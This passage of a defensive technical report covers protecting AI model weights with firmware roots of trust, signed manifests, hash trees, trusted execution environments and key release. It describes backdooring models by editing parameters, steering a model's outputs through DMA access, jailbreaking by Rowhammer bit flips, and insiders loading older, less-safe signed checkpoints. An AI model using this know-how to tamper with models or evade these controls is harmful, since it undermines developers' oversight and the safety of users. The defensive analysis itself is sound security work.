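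Titan also checks the signature on every update to the protected firmware and allows only authentic versions into the flash. Unlike a plain write-protect line, Titan can distinguish an approved update from any other write, so staff do not have to unlock the flash for routine maintenance. Even an administrator with full rights on the server cannot install firmware that Google has not signed.

Savagaonkar and Porter also describe a way to detect when administrators delete log entries. Titan signs each log message together with the next value of an internal counter that only goes up. If someone removes message 1,042, the gap is visible, and even an insider with the highest rights on the machine cannot sign a replacement. But the messages come from software on that machine, so an insider who controls this software could have Titan sign false ones.

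Google's *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* reports trials of the same arrangement with the firmware of management controllers and network cards. The online guide *Google Titan* notes that Microsoft's Project Cerberus has similar functions. The Cerberus chip also intercepts traffic between a processor and its flash memory. A signed manifest lists the acceptable firmware versions and the regions of flash that may change while the machine runs, so firmware can save settings without opening its code to changes.

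Customers cannot inspect the design of a closed security chip, so they have to trust its maker. To reduce this dependence, Google, the non-profit company lowRISC and other partners publish the hardware design, tests and reference firmware for a chip called OpenTitan. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced the start of production and described OpenTitan as the first commercially available open-source root of trust to support secure boot with SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA signatures should withstand quantum computers, which could one day forge the signatures that most devices now accept. This matters for secure boot because nobody can update a signature check built into ROM. Publishing the design lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it does not prove that a particular chip matches the design.

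Caliptra, another open design, is a block that chip makers build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists both Caliptra and Titan. Caliptra measures what runs inside a chip package and gives the package a unique identity. Titan sits outside the package, between the boot flash and the machine's main devices, and helps Google authorise or revoke the code those devices run. To get round Caliptra, a technician would have to tamper with the processor package, which is much harder than reaching wires on a circuit board.

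### The start-up chain of an NVIDIA GPU

Modern AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain several smaller processors. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu and colleagues reconstructed how the H100 GPU starts. In some servers, an external security chip checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware again. The FSP then starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, and the GSP starts another security processor, SEC2.

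The GSP's firmware comes from the server, where an administrator may be able to alter it. NVIDIA distributes it with the driver, a program that runs on the server's main processor. The driver loads two programs into unprotected memory and sends the FSP the first program's location, hash and signature, along with public keys. The FSP copies the first program and then checks the signature. The first program copies the second into the GPU's own memory and checks it there. If the originals were checked instead, an insider could change them after the check and before the GPU used them.

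The public keys in the message are no use to an insider as long as the FSP checks them against something inside the GPU. If it accepted any key that arrived with the firmware, an administrator could send their own. NVIDIA has published little about this part of the design, so Gu and colleagues worked from the company's open-source drivers, its patents and a forum post by one of its engineers. These sources conflict on whether the FSP or SEC2 produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues consider this unimportant for security because both are inside the trusted part of the GPU, but the conflict shows how much customers have to accept without proof.

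The company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA and that, once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. It also lists rollback among the threats that the design addresses.

Since NVIDIA holds the signing key, nobody at an AI developer can approve new GPU firmware, not even an executive who can overrule every internal control. The developer depends on NVIDIA's staff instead. The chain of signature checks covers only NVIDIA's firmware, so a GPU with correctly signed firmware will run a poisoned model just as well as the approved one.

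### Hardware locks that close during start-up

After start-up, the operating system may have enough rights to overwrite the stages that ran before it. If those stages include the program that checks updates, an insider who exploits a flaw in the operating system could change which software the machine accepts at the next start. IBM engineers addressed this in the 4758, a security card for servers that reached the market in 1997. In *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor*, Smith and Weingart (1999) assumed that any rewritable software on the card might behave "arbitrarily badly".

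The card runs four layers of code in a fixed order. Miniboot 0 is in ROM. Miniboot 1, the operating system and the application are in flash, and only Miniboot is supposed to change them. A separate microcontroller stores a number that the designers called a trust ratchet. A reset sets it to 0 and forces the processor to start again from ROM. Each layer raises the number before starting the next layer, and no software can lower it.

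The microcontroller checks this number before allowing any write to the flash. It allows writes to the code layers while the number is 0 or 1, when Miniboot is running, and blocks them once the number reaches 2, when the operating system has taken over. Malicious code in the operating system can still issue the command to overwrite Miniboot 1, but the command never reaches the memory chip. Resetting the card makes writes possible again, but it also restarts Miniboot 0, so the malicious code is no longer running by then.

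Smith and Weingart considered two other ways of telling good code from bad. Good code could have sent the lock a password, but they doubted they could hide the password from malicious software. The lock could also have checked which addresses the processor was reading instructions from, but malicious code might call a trusted routine as part of its own program. The order of start-up was simpler to enforce because trust only decreases as start-up proceeds.

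The same locks protect the verification keys. Each rewritable layer's public key is stored in flash next to the layer's code. The layer's owner can replace the key through a signed update, which Miniboot 1 checks and installs early in start-up. Once the ratchet advances, nobody can change the key until the next reset. Rewritable memory can therefore hold a verification key safely, as long as the hardware limits when it is writable. The owner can also replace the key if the matching private key leaks, which is impossible with a key in ROM.

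A technician could try to open the card and replace the flash chips. To prevent this, IBM wrapped the electronics in layers of fine conductors and embedded them in a material that closely resembles the conductors, so that drilling in would almost certainly break one. The card erases its secrets if a conductor breaks, or if it is exposed to extreme cold or radiation, which an attacker might use to prevent the erasure. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, a later paper by Smith, Perez, Weingart and a colleague, reports that after independent evaluation the card earned the first certificate at the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for such devices. One drawback is that a card left in cold storage also erases its secrets. IBM could have offered a way to revive such cards but decided against it, because nobody could reliably distinguish an undamaged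 card from a skilfully rebuilt one.

### Protection, detection and recovery

A device that rejects altered firmware also needs a way to recover. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-193, describes mechanisms for protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering quickly and securely. Titan's check on updates is an example of protection. Its check at start-up detects changes, including those that a technician makes by connecting directly to the flash.

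To recover from damaged firmware, the device needs a good copy and a way to install it without relying on the damaged code. The IBM card keeps two regions for Miniboot 1, so the old copy remains usable until the new one is complete. If neither works, Miniboot 0, which runs from ROM, can accept an emergency repair. Miniboot 0 is too simple to check public-key signatures, so the card and the authority that repairs it use a shared secret instead.

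Recovery can conflict with protection against rollback. The safest backup is a copy that nobody can write to, but if the factory installed it years ago, it may contain flaws that later versions fixed. If the device accepts the old copy, insiders can roll back the firmware just by damaging the current version, but if it rejects the copy, it may not recover at all. Designers can reduce the problem by using the old copy only to fetch and check a current version, or by updating the backup after each new version has proved reliable.

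Many devices in an AI server need their firmware verified. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* explains that a platform may need several independent roots of trust, because components such as disk controllers can have their own processors and firmware. It also distinguishes the manufacturer's authentication of an update from the owner's authorisation to install it. If the device enforces both, the owner's staff cannot install firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and the owner can refuse an authentic version that it does not want.

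### Two failures

In July 2024, the firmware-security company Binarly disclosed a failure it called PKfail. Most PCs and servers use UEFI Secure Boot to check the program that loads the operating system. The lists of accepted keys are stored in rewritable memory, and whoever holds the private half of the "Platform Key" can ultimately change them. The firmware supplier AMI had given manufacturers a test Platform Key marked "DO NOT TRUST", which they were supposed to replace with their own. Several did not, and the private half of one test key had leaked in a public code repository. Binarly found more than 200 affected models from manufacturers including Dell, Intel and Supermicro, with firmware released over about 12 years.

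Signature checks assume that only the legitimate owner has the signing key, and in PKfail that key had leaked. The devices still rejected changes without a valid signature, but a system administrator with the leaked key could add their own key to the accepted list and then start an altered operating system. Manufacturers fixed the problem by replacing the test keys through firmware updates. Measured boot offers some protection against this attack, because many machines also measure their lists of accepted keys, and a verifier with the approved list would detect an extra key.

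The second failure affected baseboard management controllers (BMCs), small computers inside servers that let staff manage the servers remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that technicians can log in to a BMC and get full access to everything in the server. In January 2025, the server maker Supermicro fixed a flaw, found by NVIDIA's security researchers, in how its BMCs checked firmware updates. In September 2025, Binarly disclosed two more flaws, one of which bypassed the January fix. According to Binarly, the other could also bypass the BMC's hardware root of trust. The flaws affected a range of Supermicro's server boards.

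In these cases, the signing key was still secret and nobody had replaced the verification key, but the signature check did not necessarily cover the code that would later run. The update file specified which parts the BMC would check, so an insider with administrative access could make the BMC check approved data and install something else. Supermicro issued corrected firmware with stricter checks and said it knew of no attacks that used the flaws. But the flawed versions still have valid signatures, so on a BMC without rollback protection, an administrator could reinstall one and exploit the flaw again.

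## Verifying model weights before they are loaded

A GPU checks signatures only on its firmware, so a developer who wants to protect the weights has to add two more checks. The operating system verifies the loader, the program that reads a model's files and copies the weights to the GPU. The loader then verifies the weights. The method is the same as for firmware, but a firmware image is usually a few megabytes, while a large model can fill a terabyte or more. A developer may also keep hundreds of versions, with several in use at once.

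Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that download published models to check a model's signature before testing its behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they argue in joint guidance that no amount of testing can establish what a file is, "only how it behaves". The article also describes BadEngram, an attack in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A hash check would detect a change that small, which testers may miss.

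### Signed manifests

Besides the weights, which developers often split across several files, a model usually has a configuration file that describes its structure and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model processes. If the developer signed each file separately, an insider could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. The developer therefore lists all the files in a manifest, with a hash for each, and signs the manifest.

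The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a common format for such manifests, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The manifest and signature are in a separate file, so signing leaves the model's files unchanged. One signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each manifest entry gives a file's path and hash, so renaming a file also causes a mismatch.

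Developers can sign a model with a plain key, with a company certificate, or through a service called Sigstore. Sigstore ties the signature to an identity such as an email address, so the signer has no long-term key to manage. The project's guide, *Model Signing*, also describes support for PKCS #11, a standard interface to hardware that stores keys. The signing key can stay in that hardware instead of on an engineer's computer, where a colleague might copy it.

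A loader that enforces the manifest would work like this:

1. It copies the manifest and its signature into memory that other programs cannot write to.
2. It checks the signature with a verification key that is part of its own signed code.
3. It stops if a listed file is missing or if the model's folder contains a file that the manifest does not list.
4. It copies each file into the protected memory, hashes the copy and compares the result with the manifest.
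5. If everything matches, it interprets the files and sends the weights to the GPU.

The loader must finish the comparison before it interprets any of the file. F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security warn that Pickle, a common format for model files, can run arbitrary code when a program loads an untrusted file. If the loader loaded such a file before the comparison, an insider's code in the file could disable it.

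Signing tools do not by themselves prevent a server from loading altered weights. IBM signs models in its Granite series and publishes a command for checking them, which specifies the IBM email address that the signature must belong to. But whoever runs the command chooses that address and decides what to do if the check fails. On a developer's own servers, a system administrator could put a different address in the start-up script or delete the check. The check therefore belongs inside a loader that an earlier stage of start-up has verified.

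Developers also have legitimate reasons to change weights after training, and they often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The quantised copy has a different hash and needs its own signature, and an insider who controls the conversion could tamper with the weights before anyone signs the result. Sharif has proposed a specification that covers signatures for both full-precision and quantised weights, but it is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force and has no status as a standard.

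### Hash trees

Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so the work of hashing a file cannot be divided among processors. This makes it slow for very large files. The loader also has to read the entire file before it can detect that any part is wrong.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids both problems. The developer divides the file into blocks and hashes each block *bᵢ* to get a leaf, *hᵢ* = H(*bᵢ*). The developer then pairs the leaves and hashes each pair to get a parent, H(*h₁* ‖ *h₂*), where ‖ again joins two values end to end. Repeating this with the parents eventually leaves a single hash, the root. A change to any block changes its leaf, the parent of that leaf, and so on up to the root, so the manifest only needs to contain the root.

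Many processors can hash different blocks at once. The loader can also check one block without reading the others if it has the neighbouring hash at each level, because the block and those hashes are enough to recompute the root. If a block fails, the loader can identify it and fetch another copy.

Linux has a built-in version called dm-verity, which checks a whole disk or partition. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it is intended to be part of a verified start-up. Whenever a program reads from the disk, the kernel hashes the blocks being read and follows the hash tree up to the root hash. If the hashes do not match, the read fails, so weights that an administrator has altered on the disk never reach the loader. A related feature, fs-verity, builds a hash tree for a single file and then makes the file read-only, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by AlmaLinux.

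The root hash needs the same protection as any other reference hash, because an administrator could prepare a second disk with a poisoned model and a hash tree that matches it.

Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights of one byte each, and the developer divides them into blocks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes). The tree then has about 954,000 leaves, with 20 levels above them because each level has half as many hashes as the one below. dm-verity's tree is wider and shallower. In the Linux kernel documentation's example, blocks are 4,096 bytes and each node holds 128 hashes. The table applies both layouts to the same model.

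| | 1 MiB blocks, 2 hashes per node | 4 KiB blocks, 128 hashes per node |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | About 954,000 | About 244 million |
| Levels above the leaves | 20 | 4 |
| Total size of the leaf hashes | 30.5 MB | 7.8 GB |
| Data needed to check one block | The block and 640 bytes of hashes | The block and 16 KiB of hashes |

Small blocks suit an operating system, which reads small pieces of many files. A loader reads all the weights, so large blocks are more practical, and their hashes take up only about 0.003% as much space as the model. Assuming the server can hash 100 GB per second, which would require dozens of ordinary processor cores working in parallel, a full check of a 1 TB model takes 10 seconds. That is a minor delay for a server that then runs the model for days.

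### Checking before every request

Banerjee suggests in his essay that hardware could force a check of the model's hash before every request. This would catch weights swapped while the server was running, which a check at start-up would miss. But in the example above, every user would wait 10 seconds before the model began to answer. If eight GPUs each held an eighth of the weights and hashed 100 GB per second, the wait would still be 1.25 seconds, and the GPUs would spend that time reading weights for the check.

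To be useful, a hardware check would have to hash the weights in the GPU's memory, since these may differ from the copy on the disk even if the file there is intact. Serving software often rearranges weights as it loads them, and the rearranged copy no longer matches the hash in the manifest, so the loader would have to compute a new reference hash for it.

A workable version would check every block once, during loading, and store the resulting root in a register that software cannot overwrite. Before each request, the hardware would compare the 32 bytes in this register with the approved root, which takes negligible time. The server could also include the root in a signature on each answer. Sharif's draft similarly describes signatures that link every output to the model that produced it. The security of this version depends on how well the weights in memory are protected after the check.

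The hardware could also check a random sample of blocks. If an insider has changed a fraction *f* of the blocks, a random sample of *k* blocks includes at least one changed block with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. Suppose the insider changes 0.02% of the weights, as in BadEngram, and the changes are concentrated in 0.02% of the blocks, or about 190 blocks. Checking 1,000 blocks would take about 10 milliseconds and find the change 18% of the time. With a new sample for each request, the chance of finding it would reach about 95% after 15 requests. If the changes were spread evenly through the model, nearly every block would contain some, and checking a single block would probably be enough. The first few users might still get answers from the altered model before sampling revealed the tampering.

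### Releasing the key only to approved software

All these checks depend on a loader that the administrator cannot interfere with. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three properties of a TEE: its memory is inaccessible even to the operating system's kernel, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed attestation report on the code it is running. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Amazon has its own version.

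Developers use TEEs mainly to prevent theft. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only to approved software:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to the key service.
2. A server starts the loader inside a TEE, and the hardware measures the loader's code.
3. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys and obtains an attestation report that contains its measurement and the temporary public key.
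4. The key service checks the report's signature and looks for the measurement on its list of approved software.
5. If it finds a match, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the loader has the private half, so an administrator who intercepts the message cannot read it.
6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* divides the key service's work among several programs. A key broker receives the request and forwards the evidence to an attestation service. The attestation service gets the approved measurements from another service and can send a GPU's report to NVIDIA for checking. An insider could target any of these programs or the list of approved measurements.

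The GPU needs protection too, because a TEE in the main processor does not automatically include it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one design in which the processor and the GPU each have a TEE. The loader decrypts the weights in the processor's TEE, then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. In another design, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the server forwards encrypted data. A one-terabyte model also needs several GPUs. NVIDIA states that its HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them.

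### When key release stops substituted weights

Key release can stop an insider from altering the encrypted weights if the developer uses authenticated encryption. This adds a short tag to the data, and decryption fails if anyone has changed the data or the tag. Some encryption methods without a tag allow controlled changes. In counter mode, for instance, flipping a bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted weights, so an insider who knows a weight's original value can choose the new one.

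AES-GCM, a widely used form of authenticated encryption, can process at most about 64 GiB in one message, so the developer has to divide a terabyte of weights into pieces, each with its own authentication tag. If two versions of a model use the same key, an insider might swap pieces between them, and each piece would still decrypt correctly. The developer can prevent this by including each piece's version and position in the data that its tag covers, or by checking the decrypted weights against a signed root hash.

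An insider might instead encrypt a poisoned model with the proper key. Key services can grant permission to encrypt separately from permission to decrypt. Since encrypting a file does not reveal any weights, a developer concerned only with preventing theft may let many people encrypt.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that works with many models and contains no secrets, so it rarely has to change and outsiders can inspect its code. But the attestation report then identifies only the loader, not the model. If the loader accepts any file, an insider can give it an unencrypted poisoned model, and the report will be identical to the one for the approved model.

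The loader can solve this by requiring a signed manifest. It can also add the manifest's hash to its measurements before loading the weights, so that the attestation report identifies both the program and the model.

An insider could bypass the approved loader and run a poisoned model with ordinary software. The key service would not release the key, but the insider would not need it, because it only unlocks the approved weights. Something else the server needs, such as users' questions, must therefore also depend on attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a suitable method, although their purpose is to keep users' data private. The user's software obtains the attestation report, checks it, and encrypts the question with a public key from the report, so that only the attested program can decrypt it. If the report also identifies the model, a server with substituted weights never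 receives a question it can decrypt.

An approved measurement shows which loader is running, but that loader may be faulty or malicious. An engineer who compiles the loader from source code that several colleagues have reviewed could add a hidden option that skips the manifest check, and the reviewers would not see it in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, a process that always produces an identical program from the same source. A second person can then build the loader independently and compare the hashes before anyone approves the measurement. Every step has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished program. The tools that both people use also have to be sound, because a compromised compiler could insert the same malicious code into both copies.

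TEEs do not stop a machine's operator from switching it off or refusing to run the model. NVIDIA lists such attacks on availability, along with flaws in the application, among the threats its design does not protect against.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, released a draft standard called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which combines a manifest with key release. It is designed for AI companies whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. Its main purpose is to keep the customer from taking the weights, but the manifest also fixes which weights and software belong together.

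OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, describes the exchange in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign it. The key service stores the identity of the correct manifest in advance, because otherwise an insider could create a new manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it as genuine.

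The exchange then follows the key-release steps above, with a few additions. The key service first sends the server a single-use challenge, which the attestation evidence must include. The manifest can require a report from the GPU as well as from the processor, and the key service checks for revocations. WCM can also link its manifest to an OpenSSF signature, which connects the weights to the publisher who signed them.

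OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The company also says that two independent builds of its software tools produced identical output across 5,948 files.

The public test suite is weaker evidence. Its 91 cases, in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the server's handling of the key, and models derived from other models. OPAQUE's reference software passes all of them, but the tests use invented certificates instead of real ones from processor makers and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's report. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification.

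Siddique also ran a demonstration in which the key service released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. Help Net Security notes that the public version runs in a single ordinary program with a placeholder key. It shows that the decision rule works as written, but a company would need to test its own machines to find out whether the hardware produces trustworthy reports.

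The tests also cannot show that a server erases its key. WCM requires each server to renew its authorisation regularly, and to stop serving and wipe the key if the authorisation lapses. Siddique points out that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory. The key service also cannot detect an attacker who has extracted a chip's attestation key, and OPAQUE acknowledges that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on these chips.

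Siddique warns that attestation does not remove any function for exporting the weights from approved serving software. The same applies to a function for loading another model. Key release controls access only to the weights named in the manifest, so reviewers who want to prevent substitution have to confirm that the software will not load any others.

A month before WCM, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a format for signed records of which software ran and which policies applied. The company argued that having the weights and controlling the machines does not prove that an approved model ran unmodified. TRACE would make tampering detectable, whereas WCM blocks loading by withholding a key.

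### The cost of confidential computing

Encrypting data on its way to and from a GPU slows the system down. NVIDIA measured the slowdown by running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion weights, with protection on and off on the same HGX B300 system with Intel's TEE technology. The tests used between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests.

Protection reduced the amount of text each GPU produced by 2.0% to 7.5% when inputs and outputs were 1,024 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The loss was largest at 128 simultaneous requests. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, the loss was 1.0% to 3.6%. NVIDIA describes performance as "up to 98%" of the unprotected system, while the throughput figures in its table range from 92.5% to 99%.

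These figures come from the company that sells the GPUs, and they cover one model on one kind of server. The serving software included changes that reduce the slowdown from protection, so a developer with different software might see a larger slowdown. The measurements also cover a system that is already answering requests. Attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and does not delay individual answers. Loading the weights is likely to take longer, however, because encryption slows data moving from the main processor to the GPU.

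### An old checkpoint with a valid signature

Suppose a developer releases a checkpoint in January and later discovers that users can easily talk it into giving dangerous instructions. In March, the developer releases a checkpoint with better safety training. An insider then changes a server's settings so that it loads the January version. The hashes match the manifest, the signature is valid, and the approved loader is running. If the key service still releases the January key, the server will start normally with the less safe model.

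This is a rollback attack applied to weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar danger with old loaders. If a developer retires a loader because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start the old loader, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. The developer therefore has to remove the measurement as soon as it retires the loader, and it would have to revoke approval for retired checkpoints just as promptly.

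Counters that reject old firmware are less useful when applied to model weights. Each firmware version usually replaces the last, but a developer may run several models at once, and their checkpoints do not form a single sequence. Researchers may need an older checkpoint to compare it with its successor, and some customers may have built products that depend on it. A counter that made the older checkpoint unusable everywhere would stop this legitimate work.

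Signing every checkpoint, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, helps staff trace where a set of weights came from. But many checkpoints date from before the model had any safety training, and if public servers accept anything with the developer's signature, an insider can load any of them. The developer therefore needs one signature to confirm that a checkpoint came from a certain training run and another, made with a different key, to approve it for public use. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the OpenSSF format, it had a section reserved for additional information of this kind, but support for it was still to come.

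The approval could specify the root hash, the group of servers that may load the weights, and an expiry date. A research server could then run the January checkpoint while a public server rejected it. Expiry dates depend on a reliable clock, because an administrator could make an expired approval valid again by setting a server's clock back. Regular renewal from a key service, as in WCM, avoids relying on the server's clock, but working models will eventually stop if the key service fails.

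The developer could also withdraw the January key, which would make the encrypted copies useless to any server that does not already have the key but would not affect unencrypted copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that weights normally exist unencrypted outside a TEE when training ends, and they recommend destroying those copies for the most sensitive models. If an unencrypted copy survives and the loader accepts unencrypted files, the insider can load it without the key.

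However, developers have a good reason to keep the old version available. If the March checkpoint turns out to have a serious fault, engineers may need to restore the January one within minutes. They would make the same change to the server's settings as the insider, so the server could distinguish a legitimate rollback from an attack only by checking for a current approval for the older checkpoint.

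## Tampering after the check

A current approval determines which weights a server may load, but the server could be using different weights an hour later. After the loader checks the weights and copies them into GPU memory, they may stay there for days. An insider who can write to that memory can change the model without changing any files.

Programmers call the interval between verifying data and using it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose an insider alters some of a model's weights in memory after the loader has verified them. The file on disk still matches its manifest, the manifest's signature is still valid, and the attestation report looks normal because it lists what the machine measured while loading. When someone restarts the server, the loader replaces the altered weights in memory with the approved ones, so an investigator may find no trace of the change.

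On an ordinary server, a system administrator can tamper with weights or settings after the check by using standard debugging tools, which can write into the memory of a running program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks those tools. Insiders must then reach the memory some other way, such as through another device in the server, a program on the same GPU or the circuit board itself.

### Reaching memory through another device

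Drives, network cards and GPUs use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write a server's memory without the main processor's help. If an insider takes over one of these devices, the operating system's permissions no longer protect the memory, because the device's writes bypass the operating system.

In October 2026, the hardware-security firm Eclypsium used this route to alter a model's weights, according to a CNN report that Scripps News carried. Working remotely on an NVIDIA computing platform, its researchers greatly increased the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the model's output advised a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user could not notice it.

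An attacker generally needs network access to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) or its data processing unit (DPU). The DPU is a network card with its own processors that handles networking and security work for the main processor. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory only if certain security settings are off.

NVIDIA told CNN that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. It added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that how well these protections work depends on how operators configure and use them. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN called them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the attacks fundamentally the same as any other DMA attack, which fits NVIDIA's view that the method is not new. CNN did not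 name the model or report how much the probability changed, so it is hard to judge how precisely an attacker could steer a model this way.

Other research suggests that attackers can get the access they need. Eclypsium's Stas Lyakhov bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and used this to install malicious start-up code and attack the host server's memory. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package common in data-centre servers. The staff who run a company's management network may not need these flaws, since they already have accounts on the BMCs.

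The usual defence is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that limits which memory addresses each device can reach. If the operating system gives the DPU access only to the areas it needs for network traffic, the IOMMU blocks the DPU from writing elsewhere. However, an administrator can often turn the IOMMU off in the server's start-up settings. The machine therefore needs to measure those settings during start-up, so that a key service can refuse keys to a server whose IOMMU is off.

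### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Accessing one row of cells very often can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change some of their bits. This attack is called Rowhammer, and researchers have used it against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. The attacker needs permission to run programs on the machine but does not need administrator rights or access to the data in the neighbouring rows.

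*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate Rowhammer bit flips on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstation graphics cards. According to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*, the bit flips cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% on an RTX A6000.

A single bit flip can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent *e*, and ten give the digits *d*, so the value is ±(1 + *d*/1024) × 2^(*e* − 15). The highest exponent bit adds 16 to *e*, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which can outweigh all the other numbers in the same calculation.

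Damage of this sort is sabotage, and users would soon notice that the model no longer worked. Subverting the model requires changing particular bits. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025), cited in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), reports jailbreaking language models (getting them to ignore their safety training) with at most 25 targeted bit flips. A Rowhammer attacker cannot freely choose which bits to flip, because only some cells are weak enough to flip.

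Later attacks avoid this limitation by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory that each program may use. If a flip redirects one of a program's entries to another page table, the program can rewrite that table to give itself access to all of the GPU's memory. It could then change any weights stored there. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes how GPUBreach gave an ordinary program this access. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two more attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, went on to take control of the host computer's memory. They worked only with the IOMMU off, which the article describes as the default in the computer's start-up settings.

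The table uses the flip counts that Lin and colleagues compiled. The counts for GPUThor, their own attack, are from tests with error correction off.

| Attack | Card | Bit flips per GB | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Model accuracy fell from 80% to under 1% |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | Control of the host's memory with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Control of GPU memory, and a route to the host with the IOMMU on |
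| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Control of the host's memory with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | Bit flips only |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | Bit flips only |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | Bit flips only |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host, even with error correction on |

NVIDIA first responded to these attacks by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), which adds extra bits to the data so that the card can repair errors. Earlier analysis suggests that these cards store one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the card correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, the card may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. ECC was enough against the first four attacks, which rarely flipped two bits so close together.

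GPUThor causes enough bit flips to overcome ECC. On an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. They found that the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting a double error, and a program can still use the corrupted data during that time. This delay was long enough for them to take control of a host with its IOMMU off. One triple error went undetected and let them take over the host even with the IOMMU on. The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

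The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three were cloud rentals, and the provider did not let customers turn ECC on.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, the company now recommends combining ECC with IOMMU isolation and watching for unusual numbers of memory errors. It also recommends data-centre products for systems that need more assurance. NVIDIA maintains that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated takeover of the host. Lin and colleagues' result with the triple error is an exception, although they found only one such error. The IOMMU also does little to protect the weights themselves,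 because a GPU accesses its own memory without going through the host's IOMMU.

Monitoring has gaps as well. Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an undetected triple error does not trigger the GPU's repair system. They recommend stronger error correction and memory chips that count how often a program accesses each row, both of which would require new hardware.

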